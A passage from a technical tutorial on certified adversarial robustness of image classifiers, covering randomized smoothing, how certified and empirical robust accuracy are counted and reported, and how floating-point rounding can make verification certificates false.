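Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies also moves by r, and for small r it mostly overlaps the old cloud, so the vote can change only a little. The largest possible change occurs with the worst base classifier, which returns A on a region that contains a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved cloud. Points far along the direction of the move gain the most probability, so this region leaves them out and keeps everything behind them. Its edge is flat and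 perpendicular to the move.

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal value is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The edge lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input in the direction of the move. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the edge by r, and the probability of A has fallen to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A still wins if the first probability is higher than the second, which is true whenever

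r < σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25, p_A at least 0.99 and p_B at most 0.01, the two inverses are about 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is 0.58. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, the radius is only 0.06. The formula holds for a base classifier of any size or design. No larger radius can be guaranteed without further information, because the base classifier with the flat edge changes its answer just beyond this one.

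Smoothing also limits how fast scores change. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(p), for the probability p of any class, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With these values as scores, the lead of A over B has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the lead by this constant gives the same radius. More noise therefore makes the scores change more slowly, but it also hides more of the image.

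### Smoothing the small network

The small network can serve as a base classifier. With σ = 0.1 and the input (0, 0), it predicts A for about 85.5% of noisy copies, B for 11.0% and C for 3.5%. The formula gives

0.05 × (1.06 + 1.23) ≈ 0.114

This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which predicts by vote, and doesn't cover the network used alone. At (0.12, 0.12), for example, the network predicts C. With the same noise around this point, A gets about 35% of the votes and B and C about 32% each, so the smoothed classifier predicts A. The network may even have adversarial examples very close to the input, as long as they take up too little space to change many votes.

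### Estimating the vote by sampling

We can compute the vote for two units directly, but for a large network nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running the network on random copies:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
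4. If the limit is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit).

The radius in step 4 is the general formula with p_B replaced by 1 − p_A, the most that all the other classes together can receive. For the small network, this would reduce the radius from 0.114 to 0.106. Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class may have come first partly by luck, and reusing the copies that selected it would tend to overestimate its probability.

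If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, the lower limit is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.57. If all 100,000 copies get the candidate class, p_A could still be below 1. The chance of a unanimous vote is p_A to the power 100,000, and the lower limit is the value of p_A at which this chance equals α = 0.001. That value is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, the radius therefore can't exceed about 0.95, even if the base classifier returns the same class for every input. Ten times as many copies would raise this cap only to about 1.09.

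The result is also slightly uncertain, because for each input there is a chance of up to one in a thousand that the random copies were misleading and the returned radius is too large. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. They add that a lower error rate takes many more samples, but this seems overstated. With the same 100,000 copies, reducing the error rate to one in a million lowers the cap on the radius only from 0.95 to 0.91. Some chance of error always remains, but it can be smaller than other risks in the system, such as a mistake in the code.

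An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies than a certificate. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests with σ = 0.25, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on the 12% of images where the vote was too close to decide. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius may still force an abstention by bringing the vote close to a tie.

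### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 97. A network trained only on clean pictures classifies noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the training images. Large pictures can tolerate more noise than small ones because their details cover more pixels. This helps smoothing on ImageNet, since the certified radius is proportional to σ.

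In 2019 no other kind of certificate worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, and each certificate took 110 seconds. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one value by the full range from black to white, or a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training on noise. Their base classifier first removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reconstruct pictures from noisy versions, and then passes the result to a standard classifier. Both models already existed, and the only adjustment was to set the diffusion model for the amount of noise in the input.

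The table shows certified accuracy at four radii. All the figures come from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, who evaluated their own method on 1,000 test images, using 10,000 copies of each.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Purpose-built denoiser and standard classifier (2020) | 33% | 14% | – | – |
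| Several networks trained on noise (2022) | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Diffusion denoiser and standard classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser improved the results most at small radii. At a radius of 3, it did worse than an ensemble of networks. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when noise hides most of the picture, the denoiser adds details that sometimes belong to another class. For the same reason, they run it only once per noisy copy. Running it in many small steps, as when generating pictures, produced sharper images that the classifier classified correctly less often.

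Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images cleaned by such a denoiser, but only 60.1% of those cleaned by one trained at σ = 0.5 alone.

These figures combine results for different values of σ, and no single smoothed classifier achieves all of them. With σ = 0.25, the diffusion method certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at a radius of 1, because the largest radius it can certify from 10,000 copies is about 0.8. With σ = 1, it certifies 13.1% at a radius of 3, but its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 82.8% to 60.0%. A user has to choose σ before knowing how large the attack will be.

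### Reducing the number of copies

Thousands of runs per input are too many for a camera in a car, and Hu and colleagues note that the computation required has limited most published tests to 1,000 images or fewer. Some methods use fewer noisy copies for easy inputs, or reuse results from a closely related classifier. *RRISE* (2026) points out that these methods still need noisy runs for every new input, and proposes estimating the radius with a separate surrogate model.

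Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee instead. Their program, ProxC, classifies one noisy copy of an input and approves the input if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and choose a value at which ProxC rarely approves an image that the certificate rejects. The method guarantees that, on average over future inputs, ProxC approves an attacker-changed prediction in at most 5% of cases.

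Using 50 more copies to choose the class brings the total to 51 runs, instead of 2,000. On ImageNet, ProxC approved correct predictions for 48.5% of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for the full certificate. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 28.0%, compared with 47.6%. The guarantee is much weaker than a certificate because it holds only on average. The error rate can be above 5% for a particular class, and ProxC proves nothing about any single approved image. It seems suitable for deciding which images need a closer look, one of the uses Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest.

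The same paper applies smoothing to text, using random edits as the noise. For a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, the full certificate covered 84.7% of test stories against the insertion of one token (a word or part of a word), but only 14.5% against the insertion of five.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing is an approximation

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, claim both a large saving and a formal guarantee. Their method, published in April 2026, takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. It doesn't run the network on noisy copies at all. The steps are:

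1. Run the network once, and compute how its last hidden layer would respond to small changes in the input.
2. Assume that this response stays linear under the noise, and treat the resulting scores as normally distributed.
3. Replace the distribution of the confidences with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class comes first.
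5. Calculate a lower limit from this count and put it into Cohen and colleagues' formula.

The lower limit in step 5 is statistically valid for the Dirichlet distribution. But the formula needs a lower limit on p_A, the probability that the real network returns the class for a noisy image, and the method doesn't show that the limit from step 5 also holds for p_A. Lin and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the error in step 3 when the scores vary little, but the theorem contains a constant that they don't compute, and the radius includes no allowance for the error. The theorem doesn't cover step 2, where the error may be much larger. With σ = 0.5, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, and there is no reason to expect the network to stay linear that far from the original.

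Their own results show that the approximation can fail badly. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling with σ = 0.5 certified the correct class for 8.4% of images at radius 0, while the new method certified 85.4%. Certification at radius 0 requires only that the lower limit on p_A be above one half. With 100,000 copies, sampling falls short of that only if p_A is below or barely above one half. So for about 77% of the images, the new method reported a clear majority that the real vote did not have.

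The radii can't be a guarantee for the underlying network either. Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81.1% at a radius of 0.5, but Carlini and colleagues note that attacks at this radius often reduce the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to almost 0%. Training on noise makes the real vote more stable, yet it slightly lowered the method's scores, which Lin and colleagues attribute to their approximation becoming less accurate. They criticise an earlier learned substitute for sampling because it has no formal guarantee, but their own method has none either, so its output is an estimate and shouldn't count towards certified accuracy.

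### Comparison with bounding an ordinary network

| | Ordinary network with a proved bound | Lipschitz network | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guarantee covers | The network | The network | The vote |
| Requirements | A verifier that supports the layers and can handle the size | A known constant for every layer | Only the ability to run the base classifier |
| Work per input | Milliseconds to hours | One run | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
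| Certainty | Proof | Proof | Small stated chance of error |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies the most images. At a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, and 41.2% for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. At a radius of 1 the gap is wider, with 54.3% for the diffusion method and 22.4% for LipNeXt. The diffusion method benefits from a classifier trained on additional images, but the smoothed network of 2019 reached 37% without them. Smoothing probably does better because its base classifier can use any layers that fit the data well.

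A Lipschitz network is the better choice if the system has to check every input as it arrives, or if any chance of error is unacceptable. Its proof still depends on the stored weights having the constants the designer intended, and rounding can change these slightly. Bounding an ordinary network makes sense when the network already exists and nobody wants to replace it. This approach also examines only the inputs near x, so it can certify a larger radius than a global constant does. At (−0.1, 0), the small network's constants certify a radius of 0.125, but an exact verifier would find the true radius of 0.225.

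The ranking changes if perturbations are measured by the largest change to any pixel value, because a Euclidean certificate then covers much less. An ImageNet certificate of radius 1 converts to only about 0.66/255 per value. On CIFAR-10, the best diffusion-based classifier of Carlini and colleagues certifies 65.5% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which guarantees robustness to changes of up to 2/255 per value. Verifiers proved almost the same share, 66.04%, for an ordinary network at this limit.

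Certifying robustness at the standard limit of 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74, and none of the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers in the comparison certifies more than 40% even at a radius of 1. For limits of that size, designers usually train an ordinary network to have tight bounds.

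## Counting results over a test set

A robustness claim about a whole network is usually a percentage of a test set. To calculate it, a tester fixes a distance and a radius, runs an attack and a verifier on every labelled input, and counts the verdicts.

### Certified, true and empirical robust accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and that survive the attacks. Between them lies the *true robust accuracy*, the share of inputs at which the network is robust, whether or not anyone has proved it. Chiron and colleagues state the relation between them:

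certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

A certificate shows that no worst-case margin is above zero, so every certified input is robust. At a robust input, no point in the perturbation set gives a competing class a higher score than the label, so no attack can succeed and the input is among the survivors. There are therefore at most as many certified inputs as robust ones, and at most as many robust inputs as survivors. Dividing the three counts by the number of test inputs gives the inequality.

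All three counts have to use the same inputs, labels and perturbation sets. If a tester attacks all 10,000 images but certifies only the first 500, certified accuracy can exceed empirical robust accuracy even though both programs are correct.

The inputs that survive the attacks but have no certificate are the undecided ones, so

certified share + undecided share + broken share = 100%

The broken share includes inputs that the network misclassifies without any change.

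The small network shows how the three accuracies can differ on four inputs with label A at radius 0.12. The bound comes from the triangle relaxation, and the attack follows the gradient from the original input without random restarts.

| Input | Bound on the margin of B | Attack | Verdict | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0) | −0.04 | fails | certified | yes |
| (−0.05, 0) | 0.035 | fails | undecided | yes |
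| (0, 0) | 0.11 | fails | undecided | no |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.21 | succeeds | broken | no |

The relaxation also rules out class C at the first input. Certified accuracy is 25%, true robust accuracy is 50% and empirical robust accuracy is 75%. Random restarts would probably find an adversarial example for the input (0, 0), and branch and bound would certify (−0.05, 0). All three percentages would then be 50%.

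### Three digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1

Raghunathan and colleagues made such a count in 2018 for three MNIST classifiers. They used the same 1,000 random test digits for all three and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1. They report errors instead of accuracies, so the error under attack is the lower bound on the worst-case error, and the uncertified share is the upper bound.

| | Network trained with a gradient bound | Network trained with a linear bound | Adversarially trained network |
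|---|---|---|---|
| Error found by the PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Error not excluded by the semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Error not excluded by the linear bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Error not excluded by the gradient bound | 35% | 93% | – |

For the adversarially trained network, the linear bound certifies nothing, so the true error could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. The semidefinite bound narrows this to between 9% and 18%. Both rows use the same network and digits, so the difference of 82 percentage points comes entirely from the bound.

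The gradient bound limits how steep the network can be anywhere in the input space. It is loose for a network that is flat only near real digits, and it doesn't apply to the adversarially trained network, which has more than one hidden layer. The linear and gradient bounds each work well only on the network trained to optimize that bound. The semidefinite bound is tighter even on those two networks, by 2 percentage points on one and 15 on the other.

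The adversarially trained network has an error between 9% and 18%, and the network trained with a linear bound has an error of at least 18%. Apart from rounding, the adversarially trained network is therefore at least as robust on these digits, although a tester who used only the linear bound would rank it last. The network trained with a gradient bound has an error between 15% and 20%. The two ranges overlap, so these results don't show whether it is more robust than the adversarially trained network.

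The best MNIST classifiers of 2018 could do better than these figures. All three networks connect every unit to every unit of the next layer. When Tjeng and co-workers applied their exact method to convolutional counterparts of two of these networks, the uncertified error was 4.4% for linear-bound training and 7.2% for adversarial training.

### Whether undecided inputs are likely to be robust

Raghunathan and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would break many of the undecided digits, because the average attack margin was −1.2 on uncertified digits and −4.5 on certified ones. But the undecided digits may be more robust than the −1.2 average suggests. If that average covers all uncertified digits, it includes the broken ones, whose margins are positive. Half of the adversarially trained network's uncertified digits are broken, so if their average margin were −1.2, the undecided half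 would average −2.4 or lower.

Exact results for other networks are better evidence. When Tjeng and colleagues settled the undecided digits of a convolutional classifier at the same radius, 84% were robust. If that proportion held here, the true error would be between 10% and 11%. This is a rough guess, because they had trained that classifier to be easy to verify, and at a radius of 0.4 the proportion was only 58%. Margins can help a tester choose which inputs to attack again, but undecided inputs should stay in a separate category until a search settles them.

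### Training with interval bounds

Adversarial training alone can leave almost every input that survives attack undecided. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for changes of up to 2/255, and 72.41% of test images survived AutoAttack. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none. They record the certified accuracy as roughly zero, but ten images are weak evidence for that figure. If a quarter of the images were certifiable, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time.

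*Certified training* puts a proved bound into the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the margins of the competing classes:

loss = log(1 + e^(m_1) + e^(m_2) + …)

Adversarial training computes this loss at the altered input that an attack finds, so the result is at most the worst loss in the perturbation set. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) replaces each margin m_j with its upper bound L_j from interval arithmetic, so the result is at least the worst loss. For the small network at (0, 0) with a radius of 0.1, the attack loss at the corner (0.1, 0.1) is 1.076. The interval bounds of 0.15 for B and −0.02 for C give a loss of 1.145.

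Suppose training reduces the size of both weights on x2 from 1 to 0.25, so that z1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.25x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.25x2). The interval bound on B's score falls from 0.4 to 0.25, which is just low enough to certify robustness against class B. The true maximum of B's score is still 0.2, at x1 = 0.1, so the network is no more robust against B than before. However, both hidden units now respond much less to x2, so if x2 helps to tell the classes apart, the network has lost much of that information.

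Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, yet Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. They cite an earlier explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. But training on intervals alone restricts the network more than necessary, because the loss also penalises combinations of values that no input produces.

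De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, therefore mix the two losses. Their method, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − w) × attack loss + w × interval loss

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Setting w to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. The mixture may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing. This doesn't matter for the final claim, because a verifier checks the network after training.

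Melis and colleagues replaced the attack loss with a term that trains the network to give an altered image the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the original. On TinyImageNet, they varied w, the weight on the interval loss, from 0.0005 to 0.05. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as w fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply when w became too small.

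They compare the methods on CIFAR-10 as follows:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.67% | about 0% | 73.55% | about 0% |
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| Teacher and intervals | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

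At radius 2/255, mixing the losses recovers about half of the ordinary accuracy that pure interval training loses, and it also raises certified accuracy. At 8/255, the three certified methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, and their ordinary accuracy is at least 19 percentage points lower than that of adversarial training. SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for limits on the largest change, does better at this radius, with 54.84% ordinary and 40.39% certified accuracy.

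Certified training also shrinks the undecided share. At a radius of 2/255, the network trained with a teacher and intervals classified 68.39% of images correctly under AutoAttack, leaving only 3.31% undecided. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a network trained this way had a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its adversarially trained teacher had an empirical robust accuracy of 93.83%. The teacher's true robust accuracy can't exceed its empirical robust accuracy, so the network with certificates is provably more robust on this test set, by at least 0.15 percentage points.

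### Six networks from VNN-COMP 2026

For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues list the results. The last column below gives a range from the certified accuracy to that figure plus the timeouts.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
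|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

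The standard network at 2/255 has a certified accuracy 5.76 percentage points higher than the wide one. But its range lies inside the wide network's range, so either could be more robust. If the same share of timed-out inputs is robust for both, the wide network is more robust whenever that share is above 74%. Some of the exact MNIST results are above that figure and others are below it, so they don't show which network is more robust.

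The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs. But if the same share of timeouts were robust for both networks in a pair, the standard network would stay ahead at 8/255 and the wide network would stay ahead on TinyImageNet, whatever that share was.

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but widening may only have made the proofs slower, not the network less robust. About 10.9% of test images for the standard network and 10.8% for the wide one were correctly classified but had a counterexample that the verifier found. The networks differ mainly in how many images the verifier could not decide.

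Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those runs used about 35 days of computation in total. Kaulen argues that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training has limited practical value if nobody can finish the proofs in a reasonable time.

The competition used 60 of these images. For each network, Kaulen drew two images that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 and three that had timed out. With about six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN proved 27 robust and found counterexamples for 11. SuperSimple, the basic tool that tries an attack and then simple linear bounds, also found 11 counterexamples but proved no images robust. The 27 proofs cover 45% of the sample, but this is not a certified accuracy, because Kaulen deliberately included many hard images.

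### What a report needs to state

A reader can interpret a robustness percentage only if the report gives:

- the distance and the radius, on the original pixel scale
- the number of test inputs and how the tester chose them
- the verifier and its time limit per input
- the attacks, with their steps and restarts
- the certified, broken and undecided shares

For the standard network at 2/255, a tester could report that α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per image, certified 66.04% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value and left 6.58% undecided. The remaining 27.38% were broken, including the 16.46% of all images that the network misclassified before any change. A shorter time limit would move some images from certified or broken to undecided.

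Results generalise more precisely beyond the test set when more inputs are tested. For a certified accuracy near 66%, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point with 10,000 randomly chosen images, three with 1,000 and more than six with 200. This sampling error is separate from the undecided share, which stays about the same as more images are tested. A better verifier reduces the undecided share but has little effect on the sampling error.

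For randomised smoothing, the report should also state the number of noisy copies and the allowed chance of error. If each certificate has at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong, then on average at most ten of 10,000 certificates would be wrong. Certified accuracy could then exceed true robust accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to affect most comparisons.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

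Many papers on randomised smoothing summarise a classifier by its *average certified radius*. Each correctly classified test image contributes its certified radius, and each misclassified image contributes zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this average.

A classifier that always predicts the same class can provably reach any average certified radius, however large, if the tester uses enough noisy copies of each input. Its votes are always unanimous, so only the number of copies limits its radius.

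In their example, a test set has two equally common classes and the noise level σ is 1. One classifier is constant, so it is right on half of the images. The other gives the correct class for 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The average certified radius ranks them differently depending on the number of copies:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
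| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier stays ahead whenever there are more than 200 copies. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this, because an image counts once however large its radius is. With 100,000 copies and a radius of 1, the constant classifier scores 50% and the other classifier scores 100%.

Improvements on easy images also raise the average far more than improvements on hard ones. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius from 2.3 to 3.1. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds nothing, because the correct class still has no majority.

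Sun and colleagues identified ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the base model and claimed the best results. Seven of these based the claim on the average certified radius alone, without an improvement at every radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, newer training methods had raised the average from 0.56 to as much as 0.76. But compared with training on noisy images, these methods lowered p_A on hard images, and the resulting models classified fewer images correctly overall.

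Sun and colleagues also tested a version of the simple method that dropped hard images during training and concentrated on easy ones. It gave the highest average certified radius yet reported on CIFAR-10, which is strong evidence that a higher average need not mean a more robust classifier. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p_A over the test set, from which a reader can calculate certified accuracy for any radius and number of copies. For certificates that don't use smoothing, certified accuracy at several radii gives much the same information.

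### Guarantees that hold on average

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues published ProxC, a less compute-intensive substitute for smoothing certificates. It guarantees only that, on average, it approves predictions that an attacker has changed for at most 5% of inputs. Its approvals shouldn't count towards certified accuracy, because the inequality above requires every counted input to be robust.

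The 5% limit on wrong approvals is a share of all inputs, including those that ProxC rejects. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved 29.01% of a ResNet-50's predictions, so the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be wrong. The measured rate of wrong approvals was 0.26% of all images. The guarantee also holds only on average over the choice of images used to set the threshold, so a particular threshold can do worse than 5%. In one test of a vision transformer at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.79%.

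Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a combination in which the full certificate checks only the images that ProxC rejects. At a radius of 0.14, the combination approved 72.35% of predictions, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate alone, and needed 829 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000. The extra 2.29 percentage points equal the measured share of images that ProxC approved but the full certificate rejected, so they are not a gain in robustness.

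A guarantee that holds on average can still give a lower bound on the percentage of predictions that are approved and stable. Used alone at a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 56.11% of predictions. The guarantee allows up to 5% of all predictions to be approved but unstable, so one can expect at least 51.11% to be approved and stable. That may be enough to audit a large dataset.

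## Checking that a certificate is true

A false certificate raises certified accuracy just as much as a true one. A program can issue a false certificate because the network rounds its results while the proof assumes exact arithmetic, because the program has a bug, or because its formula doesn't apply to the quantity it calculates.

### Networks round their results

Most networks run in 32-bit floating point, which stores each number to 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The computer can store 2²⁴ exactly, but it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. So 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 when computed from left to right, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1. The 64-bit format stores 53 binary digits and gives 1 in both cases.

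Rounding can remove a property that a function has in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

Exact verifiers are the most exposed to such errors, because they certify inputs right up to the point where the network stops being robust. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the program behind the first exact results on MNIST. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then took the allowed perturbed version of that image on which the label had the smallest lead, and changed its pixels at random by about two ten-millionths until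 a real implementation of the network misclassified it. They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the convolutions, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out.

CROWN certified none of the darkened digits, because its looser bounds stop certifying images well before the network stops being robust. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves. They also considered a simple fix, verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. They rejected it because nobody has proved that this margin is large enough, and an attacker who chooses the weights can enlarge the rounding errors.

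### The deployed network is a different function

A verifier can handle its own rounding perfectly and prove a true statement about the network in exact arithmetic, but the network in use computes something slightly different, depending on the number format and the order in which the hardware adds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this difference. In one of them, a hidden unit computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the rest of the network switches to wrong answers if the result is 0. This network classified 98.11% of MNIST test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

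The outputs of their other networks depend on the order in which numbers are added, which can change for trivial reasons. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a standard deep learning library, one network classified 0.11% of digits correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 digits. No configuration reliably detected either the backdoor that depends on the number format or the hardest of those that depend on the order of addition. The failure on the number-format backdoor is hard to dismiss, since nine of the ten configurations computed in 64 bits and networks commonly run in 32. The failure on the addition-order backdoor is weaker evidence, because that backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments they tried.

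Simple bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same number format, rounding and order of addition as the network does. Such a certificate must specify the hardware and software it covers, and it no longer holds if either changes.

### False certificates for ordinary and manipulated networks

An attacker built all the networks in that test, so it doesn't show whether rounding matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined both kinds of network, using the certifier by Tobler and colleagues. This certifier applies the Lipschitz test, which requires the label's lead over each competing class j to exceed K_j ε. It computes in exact fractions, so only rounding in the network can make its certificates false. The Lipschitz test is also loose, so one might expect its certificates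 to remain true despite such small errors.

Murray tested three 32-bit networks, trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. To find false certificates, he used an attack to move a test image across the class boundary, then moved back towards the original until he reached a certified point next to one that the network classified differently. He stopped after finding 30 for each network. Their radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. When the same networks ran in 16 bits, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

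Murray then looked for false certificates that a user might meet. He used PGD to attack each test image certified at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, allowing only images that an ordinary 8-bit file can store, and found no false certificates. Rounding errors can make a certificate false only if they exceed both the looseness of the test and the amount by which the image passed it, and in these networks the errors are tiny.

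The certifier never checks that the rounding errors are tiny, and someone who controls the weights can make them large. For example, in the small network, they could add 4,000,000 to the sum inside the first hidden unit and subtract 4,000,000 again in the scores that use this unit. In exact arithmetic these changes cancel, except that the unit is now always on, which can only lower the scores of B and C. The Lipschitz constants don't change, so the network keeps its certificate at (0, 0) for a Euclidean radius of 0.125.

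Near 4,000,000, however, the 32-bit format can store only multiples of 0.25. At the input (0.08, 0.08), which is 0.113 from the original, the unit should output 4,000,000.16 but outputs 4,000,000.25. After the subtraction, C scores 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28 instead of 0.19. This is higher than the label's score of 0.25, so the certificate is false.

Murray did the same to the MNIST network with a constant of a million in every unit of the last hidden layer. Its accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, PGD found an ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on FashionMNIST (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). PGD may have missed other false certificates.

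### Adding rounding errors to the test

No larger Lipschitz constant would solve the problem. Two inputs can be as close as we like and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and allows for rounding separately. His test requires

lead at x > K_j ε + E_x + E_S

where E_x is the most that rounding can distort the lead at x, and E_S is the most that it can distort the lead at any altered input in the perturbation set. The computed lead at x may be too high by E_x. Moving to an altered input can reduce the exact lead by K_j ε, and rounding at the altered input can take away another E_S. If something is left over, the label stays ahead in the network that actually runs.

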